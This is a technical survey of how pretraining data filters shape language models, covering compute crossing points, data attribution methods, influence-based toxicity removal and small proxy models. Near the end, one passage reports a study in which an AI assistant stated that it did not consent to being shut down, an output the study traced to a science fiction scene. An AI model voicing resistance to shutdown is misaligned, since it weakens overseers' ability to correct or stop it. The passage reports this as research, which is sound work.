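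Filtering out the junk lets this system learn the useful pattern, and its error on useful pages falls to 0. A rank-2 system learns both patterns, so filtering does not help it.

The mathematical model assumes unlimited data, so it explains why junk might stop harming a large model but not why the unfiltered pool performs better. That advantage must come from something else, such as useful text that the filters discarded or slower memorization. The mathematical model also assumes that the system can always tell the tasks apart, which is not true at the first token of a document.

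### How much computing power it would take

DCLM-Pool contains 240 trillion tokens, far more than Mohri and colleagues could train on. To estimate when all of it would beat the text kept by RefinedWeb's rules, they fitted a trend to their crossing points. They used the standard approximation for the number of arithmetic operations in training:

C = 6 × parameters × tokens processed

The paper estimates the crossing point in two ways. One assumes that the model trains on 600 tokens per parameter, a ratio taken from DeepSeek V4, and the other assumes four passes through the pool. Both give a crossing point near 10³⁰ operations, roughly 2,000 times the computation of the largest training runs the paper cites, which used about 5 × 10²⁶. The paper also cites a forecast that runs will reach 10²⁹ operations by 2030.

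The two methods give the same total but imply models of very different sizes. At 600 tokens per parameter, 10³⁰ operations would train a model with about 17 trillion parameters on about 42 passes through the pool. With four passes, the same number of operations would train a model with about 170 trillion parameters.

Both estimates assume that the trend continues far beyond the tested range. The target pool is 24,000 times as large as the largest one tested. With the largest tested pool, the 1-billion-parameter model reached its crossing point after about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, so the estimate extends the trend by about nine powers of ten. The trend fits the measurements very closely, but that is weak evidence that it holds so far beyond them. Some of the crossing points are also predictions, because the researchers extended the loss curves of runs that stopped too early.

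The loss sometimes rose again in very long runs, and the researchers warn that beyond about 100 passes the unfiltered pool may never outperform the filtered data. A better filter than RefinedWeb's rules or high-quality synthetic text could also change the point at which the unfiltered pool overtakes the filtered data.

Duplicates are another problem. A small random sample contains few copies of the same page, but the full crawl contains many. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025), near-duplicates made up 33% of one version of DCLM-Baseline and 83% of a version built from 20 times as many crawl files.

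Such copies can waste much of a model's training. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) describes a 344-million-parameter model that spent 10% of its training on repeated documents. With the most harmful number of repeats, the model did no better than one trained without repeats using 67% as much computing power. Mohri and colleagues do not expect duplicates to change their general conclusion, but their samples were too small to test this.

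They also tested only dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Jha and colleagues found that the performance of mixtures of experts started to decline after about 4 repeats of the data, compared with about 8 for dense models. Mixtures of experts did better than dense models on fresh text, but worse by 32 repeats. This could make strict filtering less attractive for mixtures of experts, but could also make them harder to train on the pool for dozens of passes.

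### When filtering still pays

Developers currently train models with far less compute than the estimated crossing point. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that uses 23.4 billion parameters per token and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. By the same approximation, this took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 1/300,000 of 10³⁰.

The best filter depends on how much a model trains, even at ordinary scales. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* with CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. They started with 128 million image-caption pairs and a filter that kept the best 10%. When the models trained on 128 million examples, counting repeats, the filter raised average accuracy by 7.5 percentage points. Beyond about 450 million examples, when each pair the filter kept had appeared about 35 times,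 training on the unfiltered pool worked better.

They describe how the value of an example falls with repetition as

bₖ₊₁ = b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

where b is its value when new, k is the number of times the model has already seen it, and τ is the number of repeats that halves its value. In one fit, b was 0.18 for the best tenth of the data and 0.10 for the fourth-best tenth. After four passes, another look at the best tenth was worth less than a first look at the fourth. According to their estimates, keeping the top 10% was best for up to 100 million examples, the top 20% for up to 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that.

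CLIP models learn by comparing examples with one another, so these numbers don't apply to language models. Fang and colleagues found that language models can tolerate more repetition than their developers might expect. Ten passes over DCLM-Baseline gave better results than one pass over a dataset ten times as large that had been cleaned only with RefinedWeb's rules. For their largest model, with 12.6 billion parameters, this result depended on doubling the weight decay, which raised the score after ten passes from 48.9 to 52.3.

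Fang and colleagues' result does not contradict Mohri and colleagues' findings. The larger dataset in Fang and colleagues' comparison was already filtered, and their largest model had about two filtered tokens per parameter. Mohri and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model had less than 0.1 in the first experiment with RefinedWeb's rules. Fang and colleagues expect their result to reverse when data is much scarcer than computing power.

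Evidence from German also supports repeating good text. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports that the average score of a 1-billion-parameter model trained on a small set of information-rich pages rose by 2.08 points when its training doubled from 100 billion to 200 billion tokens.

A moderate filter may often be the best choice. Jha and colleagues found in tests on small models that one pass over unfiltered text beat 32 passes over DCLM-Baseline, but they expect something between the two to do better than either.

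Reflection AI's experience fits this. When its researchers sorted English web pages into 20 quality levels, their smallest test models did best with the top three and their largest with the top six. In these small tests, they reduced the amount of data so that pages repeated about as often as they would in the final run. They kept the top nine levels for the final model, which trained for much longer.

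Developers can also recover useful pages with a different filter. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) reports that medium-quality pages selected by a measure of timeliness were better training data for reasoning and coding than unfiltered pages from the top quality level. Pages with a low general quality score can evidently still be valuable, but developers do not have to keep them all to benefit.

### False statements and missing skills

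Models can easily ignore random strings because they look nothing like ordinary text, but a false statement can look exactly like a true one. Mohri and colleagues expect a model of any size to learn the wrong capital if its training data often includes "The capital of France is Copenhagen".

They briefly checked how common such errors are. They searched Common Crawl for pages related to questions from MMLU, a test of general and academic knowledge, and asked GPT5-mini whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. The table gives the average numbers.

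| Subject | Support | Contradict | Related, but neither | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 | 13.22 | 7.50 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 | 10.14 | 17.41 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 | 11.07 | 13.40 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 | 14.30 | 11.23 |

Supporting pages were at least 12 times as common as contradicting ones. But this was for academic subjects, and the ratio could be much worse for rumors, health advice or politics.

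To work out when a filter would help, the researchers treated a model's answer as a vote among similar training examples. Suppose a share p of those examples is correct, and the filter keeps a share c of the correct ones and w of the wrong ones. The loss on the correct answer then falls by

gain = −log[p + (1 − p) × w/c]

The filter helps only if it keeps a smaller share of wrong statements than of correct ones. If each page in the astronomy row counts as one vote, p is 0.94, and even a perfect filter would lower the loss by only 0.07. A filter twice as likely to keep a wrong statement as a correct one would raise the loss by 0.06. A rule about punctuation or word length probably keeps true and false statements at similar rates, so w/c would be about 1 and the gain about 0.

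Averages can also hide a missing skill, such as translation in the models Shao and colleagues trained without bilingual pages. Benchmark scores can even improve while loss gets worse. Nait Saada and colleagues filtered web text by its resemblance to a set of good documents, and tried this with different sets. Stricter filtering generally improved answers to easy science questions, but with two of the sets, models trained on the most strictly filtered text were worse at predicting the good documents than a model trained on unfiltered text.

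Training without the rules would bring back some kinds of text that they remove unusually often. Reflection AI's researchers applied MassiveText's standard web rules to the mathematics, code and science pages in their final dataset and found that the rules would have deleted 80% to 88% of the tokens in each group.

More computing power may not make up for text that a filter removes. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), researchers deliberately filtered out one subject. On that subject, the filtered models improved more slowly with added computing power than the unfiltered ones, so the gap widened.

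## Tracing a behaviour back to training text

Data attribution methods estimate how much particular training texts contributed to a particular behavior of a model. They are hard to apply to cleaning rules because they score text the model was trained on, and cleaning rules remove text before training.

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4 and built an index for scoring all 365 million pages in the dataset. The index can help explain why the model gives a certain answer. But it includes only pages that passed C4's cleaning rules, so it has no information about the pages those rules removed.

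The most common scoring formula can also be applied to text the model wasn't trained on. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) defines influence as the effect of adding a text to the training set, whether or not the set already contains it. A researcher could therefore use a model trained on filtered text to score the pages the filter discarded. But the score estimates how a small amount of such text would change a model that has never seen any, which may be a poor guide to the effect of restoring all the discarded pages.

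It is safer to train a model on the unfiltered pool, score the pages that the rule would remove, and compare them with the pages it would keep. This takes a lot of compute, because training on the unfiltered pool is already one of the two training runs that an ablation needs.

### How the methods work

The simplest method searches the corpus without using the model. BM25, a standard search formula, ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. It needs little computation and works just as well on discarded text. Its main approximation is to assume that pages resembling the model's answer influenced that answer.

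Chang and colleagues tested this on 5,415 facts, such as the country where a certain college is located. BM25's top ten results included a C4 page supporting the fact in 84.5% of cases, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar, their own influence-based method. They then trained the finished model for one more step on each retrieved page. TrackStar's pages raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, and BM25's by 0.83. This test favors TrackStar, which selects pages whose training step would push the model toward the answer. The influential texts often did not state the fact.

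For the prompt stating that the Munich Symphony Orchestra originated in Germany, TrackStar ranked a listing for an Amsterdam orchestra first. When asked what language "Présent" is in, the model answered "English", and one of the top pages for that answer repeated a website notice listing the languages an entry was available in. C4's rules had let this boilerplate through, and the model may have learned from it that "English" is a likely answer to any question about languages. A search for pages about the word "Présent" would probably have missed that page.

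Influence functions estimate the effect of a text from the finished model's parameters. The formula is

I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

- **z** is the text to score, and **θ** stands for the model's parameters.
- **f** is a number that measures the behavior, such as the log probability of a correct translation.
- **L(z, θ)** is the model's loss on the text.
- **∇** marks a gradient, a list showing how fast a quantity changes as each parameter increases.
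- **H**, the Hessian, is a grid of numbers describing how the average training loss curves around θ. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the text's push on the parameters into the distance they would move before the other training texts stopped them.
- **ᵀ** means that the two resulting lists are multiplied entry by entry and added up.

If the text's weight in the training average rises by a small amount ε, the behaviour changes by about ε × I(z). Removing the text has the opposite effect.

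The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters would have 10¹⁸ entries. Grosse and colleagues approximated it with EK-FAC, which treats the model's layers as independent, and applied this method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. They could still search only a fraction of the training text. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) reports that scoring a billion tokens with a 1-billion-parameter model takes 145 hours on one high-end processor. Grouping the calculations and using lower numerical precision made this about 2.5 times as fast.

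The main approximation in influence functions is to extrapolate linearly from the finished model, as if training had reached a single lowest point of the loss. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) compared the estimates with the actual effects of removing single images from the training sets of five small image classifiers and retraining from scratch. The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects ranged from −0.08 to 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The estimates agreed much better (0.52 to 0.99) with the effects of adjusting the finished model to forget the image while keeping its other predictions. Cleaning rules act from the start of training, so their effects correspond to retraining from scratch.

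Datamodels avoid these calculations by training many models on random subsets of the data. Researchers then fit an equation that predicts the behavior from the texts in each subset:

f(S) ≈ w₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here sᵢ is 1 if subset S contains text i and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is that text's estimated contribution. The main approximation is that contributions add up. The method needs many training runs, so Chang and colleagues consider it impractical for pretraining. In principle, though, each sᵢ could stand for a whole cleaning rule instead of a single text. Testing ten rules would then need only a modest number of small models, and the method would amount to a set of ordinary ablations analyzed together.

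TRAK, a related method, calculates the contributions from gradients, so it needs far fewer training runs. It compresses each text's gradient with a random projection and uses products of these compressed gradients in place of the Hessian. The compression loses information, and the method still assumes that contributions add up. The main practical problem is storage. Chang and colleagues' index, which uses similar compression, takes 87 terabytes. Li, Le and colleagues (2026) report in *LoRIF* that another method of this kind needed 575 gigabytes for 233,000 texts, even with the smallest version of GPT-2.

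A fourth group of methods follows the training trajectory, the sequence of parameter values that a model passes through as it learns. TracIn, the simplest, compares gradients at several saved checkpoints. More exact methods follow the push that a text gave the model through every later step. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, give a standard formula for how the loss on a test text v changes if training skips text z at step t:

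change in loss ≈ ηₜ ∇L(v, θ_end)ᵀ M ∇L(z, θₜ)

The learning rate ηₜ sets the size of the step. M describes how later training amplifies or shrinks the effect of that step, and is the product of the terms (I − ηₛHₛ) for all later steps s, where I is the identity matrix. A positive result means the text helped.

These methods need a record of the training run and calculations for every step. Their main approximation is again a straight line, this time at each step, and the errors accumulate. Many also assume simple gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with an optimizer called AdamW. When Deng and colleagues adapted the formula to AdamW, the rank correlation between its estimates and the results of retraining GPT-2 rose from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84, depending on the learning rate. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the adapted formula's correlation was 0.28–0.67.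 The retraining in these tests skipped each text at only one step.

### Estimating a rule's effect from influence scores

The definition of influence leads to a simple estimate of what a cleaning rule does. This is a derivation from the definition, not a published result. Suppose the rule removes a share r of the pool's tokens. The average loss per token over the unfiltered pool is

L(pool) = (1 − r) × L(kept) + r × L(removed)

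With the number of training tokens held fixed, kept text takes the place of removed text, and the model minimizes L(kept) instead. The difference is

L(kept) − L(pool) = r × [L(kept) − L(removed)]

The rule therefore gives the kept text extra weight r and takes the same weight from the removed text. Since influence is the change in behavior per unit of weight,

change in f ≈ r × (mean influence of kept text − mean influence of removed text)

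Both means are per token, so long pages count for more than short ones.

For example, let f be the log probability that a model gives to a correct translation, and suppose a rule removes 5% of the tokens. The removed text has a mean influence of 1.9 and the kept text −0.1. The estimated change is 0.05 × (−0.1 − 1.9) = −0.1, which would lower a probability of 50% to about 45%. Of this change, −0.095 comes from losing the removed text and −0.005 from giving the rest more weight. (If training has truly reached a minimum, influence averages zero over the whole pool, as it does here: 0.95 × −0.1 + 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.)

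The estimate needs only two averages, so a researcher could score a random sample of pages instead of the whole pool. The sample would have to be large, because Grosse and colleagues found that a small share of texts have far more influence than the rest.

Large removals are a more serious problem. For example, a rule might remove some share of a rare symbol's occurrences from the training text of a model that learns only how often each symbol occurs. For this case, the table compares the straight-line estimate of the change in the symbol's log probability with the true change.

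| Occurrences removed | Estimated change | True change |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.10 | −0.11 |
| 50% | −0.50 | −0.69 |
| 90% | −0.90 | −2.30 |
| 100% | −1.00 | No lower limit |

If the rule removes every occurrence of the symbol, the straight-line estimate leaves it with 37% of its original probability, but the true probability is zero. The estimate is therefore worst when a hard cut-off removes one kind of text completely, as C4's rule did with curly brackets. Bae and colleagues found a similar problem in a small image classifier, where the estimate's error rose sharply as they removed more examples.

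If ten pages teach a model the same fact, removing any one of them has little effect because the other nine remain. Adding up these ten small effects therefore underestimates the effect of removing all ten pages. Cleaning rules tend to remove similar pages together, so this error would be common.

The estimate also assumes that the tokenizer stays the same. If a cleaning rule removes a symbol from the text used to build the vocabulary, as may have happened with T5, influence scores will not show the effect.

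### How well scores predict retraining

A common test of attribution is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Researchers remove different subsets of the training text, retrain the model each time, and compare the actual changes with those predicted by adding up the attribution scores. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes.

Li, Le and colleagues ran this test with the smallest GPT-2 on a set of Wikipedia articles. EK-FAC had an LDS of 0.39 but took 20 hours to answer 487 queries. Their own method, LoRIF, stores gradients in a more compressed form and answered the same queries in under five minutes with an LDS of 0.34. A plain comparison of gradients scored 0.06. They also applied LoRIF to models of 7 and 70 billion parameters, but retraining these would have taken too much compute, and they searched only the fine-tuning data for the sources of behaviour.

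In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested whether attribution works while a model is learning a new skill. They trained small models on web text mixed with four kinds of synthetic arithmetic text: worked examples, single facts such as "88 * 2 = 176", verbal instructions, and code. They tested the models on problems that combined two operations in an order missing from the training text. They scored blocks of 512 tokens with MAGIC, which follows the actual training steps exactly, apart from the straight-line approximation.

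Over a full training run of 30,518 steps, the numbers grew so large that 44.7% of the scores were unusable. Limiting their growth made every score usable, but the LDS was only 0.17 to 0.22, which the researchers describe as near chance. Over windows of 100 steps, scores for the larger model predicted the results of retraining very well. In one test on the smaller model, a window of 400 steps gave an LDS of −0.08, though the batch size had changed too.

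| Study | What retraining removed | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Bae and colleagues | One image, from the whole run | −0.08 to 0.12 |
| Lee and colleagues | Sets of blocks, from the whole run | 0.17 to 0.22 |
| Li, Le and colleagues | Random subsets, from the whole run | 0.34 to 0.39 |
| Deng and colleagues | One text, from one step (GPT-2) | 0.73 to 0.84 |
| Lee and colleagues | Sets of blocks, from a 100-step window | 0.86 to 0.99 |

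The rows are not strictly comparable because the models and methods differ. But the best agreement comes from changes to a single step or a short window, whereas a cleaning rule changes the whole training run.

Lee and colleagues also deleted each kind of arithmetic text, much as a cleaning rule would, and continued training for eight passes over the remaining data. The model trained without worked examples solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 when the researchers deleted the same amount of text at random. The formula above would have predicted little change, because helpful and harmful blocks largely canceled out, leaving worked examples with a mean score near zero. The scores covered only a short window, which may explain the error. Worked examples also shared the format of the test, so the model may have lost the answer format as well as the arithmetic.

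Scores for individual blocks did not carry over to other training runs. When the researchers changed the random seed, batch size or optimizer, the correlation between the old and new rankings was at most 0.09. But worked examples and single facts were consistently overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. Attribution may therefore be more reliable for kinds of text than for individual pages, which is the level at which cleaning rules work.

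### Repeated facts and misleading look-alikes

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested the effect of redundancy. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, so they knew which documents had taught each fact. TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time when each fact had one document, but found fewer than 10% of the right documents when each fact had 50. With the same change, EK-FAC's success rate fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents that looked like the test questions reduced TRAK's success to almost zero. BM25 did well throughout, helped by the functions' unusual names.

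They traced part of the problem to averaging scores over a whole document when only a few tokens state the fact. Another part came from the usual loss, whose gradient shrinks as the model becomes more certain:

∇(usual loss) = (1 − p) × ∇(negative log-odds)

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct token. At p = 0.99, the usual gradient is a hundredth the size of the alternative on the right, so a well-learned fact produces very little signal.

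Yu and colleagues then switched to the alternative gradient and checked the results by retraining on a separate set of real facts. Removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest lowered the model's accuracy by 40% with the new gradient, compared with 8% before. For EK-FAC, the drop rose from 30% to 46% with both the new gradient and scores based on each document's top ten tokens. This is good evidence that the new scores identify texts the model depends on, at least in fine-tuning.

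Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, compared attribution methods on practical tasks and found that none was best at all of them. For the task of choosing pretraining text, they continued training a partly trained 1-billion-parameter model on the pages each method selected. The average benchmark score was 49.8 with random selection, 50.3 with a method that compares gradients, and 50.6 with a simple classifier for educational value. The gradient method used 11 times as much computation as random selection, and the classifier used 1.07 times as much. The differences in score are small, but the gradient method showed no advantage over the classifier.

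In a second task, the methods had to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones. Adding safe examples that resembled the unsafe ones, such as polite refusals of harmful requests, sharply reduced their success. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the detection score of LESS, a gradient-based method, fell from 0.63 to 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score of WildGuard, a classifier built to recognize unsafe text, fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. Similar confusion between harmless and harmful text could affect studies of word blocklists, because both kinds of page often contain the same words.

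Attribution did better at tracing facts. When Jiao and colleagues changed names in the training text so that matching words no longer gave away the answer, gradient-based methods generally beat BM25, a keyword search method. BM25's success in other studies may therefore depend on distinctive words, such as "lentils". Many quirks, such as answering briefly, involve no such words, so a keyword search can't find the pages that teach them.

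### Removing toxic text by influence

Coalson and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of web text and used EK-FAC, an attribution method, to score each document by its influence on toxic output. They then removed the highest-scoring documents and retrained the model from scratch to test whether this reduced toxic output.

Removing up to 10% of the documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but also raised perplexity by 21% and lowered accuracy at predicting a passage's last word by 13%. Many documents scored high because of punctuation and common words such as "the". Others were mostly harmless but contained a few toxic phrases.

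The researchers made several changes. They subtracted each text's influence on harmless output, which largely canceled the effect of common words. They also scored individual tokens, favored documents with many high-scoring ones, and included the tokens next to them. They selected at most 2% of all tokens. Finally, they kept the selected tokens in the training text but penalized the model for predicting them:

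loss = −Σ log P(other tokens) + Σ log P(selected tokens)

The table compares this method with two ordinary filters, where the researchers replaced the removed documents with clean text. Toxicity is the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic completion out of 25.

| Training method | Toxicity, 160M | Perplexity, 160M | Toxicity, 1B | Perplexity, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 56.0% | 25.8 | 59.1% | 18.7 |
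| Banned-word filter | 39.0% | 25.6 | 44.8% | 18.5 |
| Toxicity classifier | 30.4% | 25.6 | 35.7% | 18.6 |
| Token-level influence | 5.4% | 26.8 | 6.5% | 22.2 |

The token-level method reduced toxicity far more than either filter, though it raised the larger model's perplexity by 19%. But the comparison does not show how much of the benefit came from finding the right tokens, because the method also penalized the text it selected, while the filters deleted theirs. Unlike deletion, a penalty teaches the model to avoid toxic words. Penalizing tokens chosen by a classifier that takes little compute might have worked nearly as well.

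The banned-word filter reduced the smaller model's toxicity by 30%, nearly as much as removing half the documents by influence, without raising perplexity. For removing whole documents, a crude rule therefore worked better than an analysis of what the model had learned, which takes much more computation.

### Is attribution worth the cost?

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should use attribution to discover reusable properties of good training data. A ranking of documents applies only to the run that produced it. But if researchers can explain why certain documents matter, they may be able to turn the explanation into a rule that takes little compute to apply to new data and needs no further attribution. Lee and colleagues' results support this argument, since they found that patterns for kinds of text repeat across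 runs while rankings of blocks do not.

Cleaning rules already select text by simple properties, but often the wrong ones. If attribution showed that the short answers C4's line rules delete mattered and the other deleted lines did not, a developer could write a rule that keeps the short answers.

Matlin and colleagues argue that a rule discovered this way should beat less computationally intensive methods on new data when each uses the same total computation, including the computation used to discover the rule. They present no new experiments, so the argument remains untested. They also point out that the toxicity study does not meet this standard, because Coalson and colleagues reused their selected tokens only within the same dataset and did not count the computation used to find them.

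When the rule and the quirk are both known, direct ablation is usually the better choice. It measures the effect instead of estimating it, and it may not take more processor time. Penedo and colleagues' test models averaged about 1,100 hours of processor time each. At Coalson and colleagues' faster rate, scoring the 28 billion tokens used in a typical run would take about 1,600 hours, even with a smaller model. Scoring a sample would take less time, but the researcher would still need to train a model on the unfiltered pool and would end up with only an estimate.

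Attribution is more useful when there are many possible causes. Once researchers have stored the gradients for a pool of text, they can reuse them to study many rules and behaviours. Matlin and colleagues also see a use for attribution when a broad category contains texts with opposite effects. For example, the pages removed by a word blocklist range from pornography to medical advice, and ablating the whole list shows only their combined effect. Attribution could suggest which kinds of page to restore first, and retraining could then test the suggestion.

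Tracing sometimes also suggests a cause that nobody had thought to test. Grosse and colleagues examined an AI assistant's statement that it did not consent to being shut down. For their largest model, the most influential passage they found was a science fiction scene in which a crew prepares to leave behind the ship's computer, Hal. They did not retrain the model without this kind of text, which Tice and colleagues later tried to filter out.

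No published study appears to have attributed a quirk to a named cleaning rule by scoring the pages the rule removes. Several attribution studies could not have done so because they started from text that others had already cleaned. Chang and colleagues used C4, Jiao and colleagues used FineWeb, and Lee and colleagues used a subset of FineWeb. A good first test case would be the loss of translation ability in models trained without bilingual pages, because retraining has already shown which pages matter.

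## Predicting a filter's effect before training

Attribution requires a trained model, but developers have to choose their cleaning rules before they train one. They can count what a rule removes with almost no work. Other forecasts take more work because they involve using existing models, training small ones, or combining the parameters of several models.

### Counting what a rule removes

The cheapest check is to list the characters, tokens, languages and kinds of page in the text before and after a rule runs, and flag anything that falls to nearly zero. To allow for how strict the rule is overall, a developer can calculate

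relative survival of x = (share of x that the rule keeps) / (share of all text that the rule keeps)

A value of 1 means the rule removes x at the average rate. C4's word list kept 58% of the pages in African American English and 92.4% of all pages, so that dialect's relative survival was 0.63. A check that flags only values near zero would miss this serious loss.

*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) applies this kind of counting to finished datasets, including how much text comes from each website. The largest source in C4, patents.google.com, supplies less than 0.05%, while arxiv.org supplies more than 12% of the documents in the first RedPajama dataset. Running the same count before and after applying a rule would show which sites lose the most.

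A random sample is enough to estimate how often common items appear, but rare items need a full count. If an item appears on none of n sampled pages, a developer can be 95% confident that it appears on fewer than about 3/n of all pages. In a dataset the size of C4, an item missing from a sample of 100,000 pages could still appear on up to about 11,000 pages.

The table applies the check to four known quirks.

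| Quirk | What the count would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| T5 cannot write curly brackets | "{" falls to almost zero | Whether the tokenizer can represent the symbol in another way |
| Under-trained tokens | Vocabulary entries that rarely or never occur in the training text | What the model does when it meets one |
| Lost translation ability | Pages with a text and its translation fall from 0.3% of the corpus to zero | How much worse the model translates |
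| Low CoQA scores after C4's line rules | Nothing, unless someone thinks to count very short answers | Whether the model lost knowledge or only the answer format |

Characters and vocabulary entries are the easiest to check because a program can list them all. Land and Bartolo call a token "untrained" only when there is clear evidence that it never occurred in the training data. The developer can get this evidence by counting the token's occurrences, but outsiders seldom can. Kinds of page are harder to check because someone must first decide which kinds to look for.

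The comparison also has to be between the raw pages and the training text. If text extraction had already removed most "&lt;" symbols, counting them only before and after C4's rules would not reveal why T5 lacks "&lt;".

Counting the pages a filter would remove does not show how much of a skill the model will lose. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, code-switched pages were more common than pages with translations, but the latter mattered far more. The effect also depends on the model. Losing accidental translations hurt Briakou and colleagues' smaller model much more than their larger one.

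### Forecasts from existing models

Public models vary widely in their training data and abilities. Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, used this variation to choose training text without training any models to guide the choice. For each of 90 public models, they measured the error rate on a benchmark and the loss on sample pages from 9,841 websites. They converted the losses to bits per byte to compare models with different tokenizers.

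If the models that predict a website's text well also tend to do well on the benchmark, the method treats that site as good training material. The score for website j is

γⱼ = Σ sign(yₖ − yₗ) × [rankⱼ(k) − rankⱼ(l)]

The sum covers all pairs of models k and l, where y is a model's error rate on the benchmark and rankⱼ is its position when the models are sorted from lowest to highest loss on the website. Using ranks keeps one model with an extreme loss from dominating the result.

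An invented example with three models shows how this works, counting each pair once.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Website's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark error | 30% | 40% | 50% | |
| Rank on a physics site | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Rank on a recipe site | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Rank on a site of keyword lists | 3 | 2 | 1 | −4 |

Thrush and colleagues took all the text from the highest-scoring site, then from the next highest, until they had enough. They also trained a simple classifier to recognize similar text so that they could select individual pages.

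The researchers tested the method on models of 160 million parameters and ranked it against other ways of selecting data on eight benchmarks. Its average rank was 1.75, where 1 is best. Training without data selection averaged 3.75, as did DCLM's quality classifier with its usual English filter. When the researchers matched the language filter to each benchmark by hand, the same classifier averaged 1.375, slightly better than the new method.

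In later experiments with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, the method's advantage on raw web text grew with model size, but it had no advantage on text that DCLM's developers had already filtered heavily. Thrush and colleagues point out that one could have predicted this from the correlations. Across websites, the correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.32 in the raw text but only from 0.23 to 0.33 in the filtered text, which left little basis for choosing some sites over others.

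A developer could forecast a cleaning rule's effect by comparing the scores of the pages it removes with those of the pages it keeps. The researchers did not test individual rules this way, and the method has two weaknesses for predicting quirks. Its predictions were less accurate for models trained on unusual data, such as code or text in many languages. It also depends on differences between models, so if all 90 models could write curly brackets, or none could, the correlations would not show which pages teach that skill.

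### Small models as stand-ins

A proxy model is a small model whose results are used to predict how a larger one would respond to the same data. The FineWeb and Dolma teams used proxy models of 1 to 2 billion parameters to choose their rules. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested how well such predictions work by training the larger models too.

They used 25 datasets, including C4, RefinedWeb, versions of Dolma with some sources left out, and versions of DCLM-Baseline with different quality classifiers. On each dataset they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds per size. That made 1,050 models. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the small models picked the one that produced the better 1-billion-parameter model:

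decision accuracy = pairs ranked correctly / all pairs

Guessing would get half of the 300 pairs right. Comparing 150-million-parameter models by their average score on ten multiple-choice tests got about 80% right. Every model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so computation grew with the square of model size, and a 150-million-parameter run took about 2% as much computation as a full-size one.

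The success rate for predicting a single cleaning rule's effect could well be lower. No two of the 25 datasets differ by just one such rule, and a pair that did would probably have closer scores than a pair such as C4 and DCLM-Baseline. Even with the same data, the scores of 1-billion-parameter models on one test had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points between runs.

Magnusson and colleagues also tried to extend the trend across several small sizes. They predicted loss from the amount of computation C, then accuracy from loss:

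loss = A / C^α + E

accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(loss − L₀))) + b

The other letters are constants fitted to the small models. None of the eight versions tested was more accurate, for the same amount of computation, than ranking the datasets using models of one small size.

Li, Fang and colleagues had found similar agreement over a wider range of sizes when they built DCLM. Across ten datasets, the scores of models with about 400 million parameters had a correlation of 0.885 with those of 7-billion-parameter models, and for 1.4-billion-parameter models the correlation was 0.919. A 400-million-parameter run took 26 hours of processor time, compared with 3,700 for a 7-billion-parameter run. Even with correlations this high, small models can rank datasets with similar scores in the wrong order.

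### Which benchmarks small models can predict

Some benchmark results are much easier to predict than others. Magnusson and colleagues could predict results on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, with 100,000 times less computation than the target models used. HellaSwag needed much larger proxies. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions were little better than guessing until the proxies were partly trained versions of the target models.

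*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, and its noise as how much one model's score fluctuates near the end of training. Both are divided by the average score. Neither measure alone predicted decision accuracy well, but the ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with it.

One way to improve the ratio is to measure the probability that a model gives to the correct answer instead of counting right answers:

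bits per byte = −log₂ P(correct answer) / length of the answer in bytes

This measure can show progress before a model gets any questions right. The table shows how often results from 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted which of two datasets would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model.

| Benchmark | Usual score | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| ARC Challenge (harder science questions) | 83.3% | 95.0% |
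| SocialIQA (social situations) | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| HumanEval (code) | 74.3% | 95.7% |
| MATH | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 59.7% | 61.7% |
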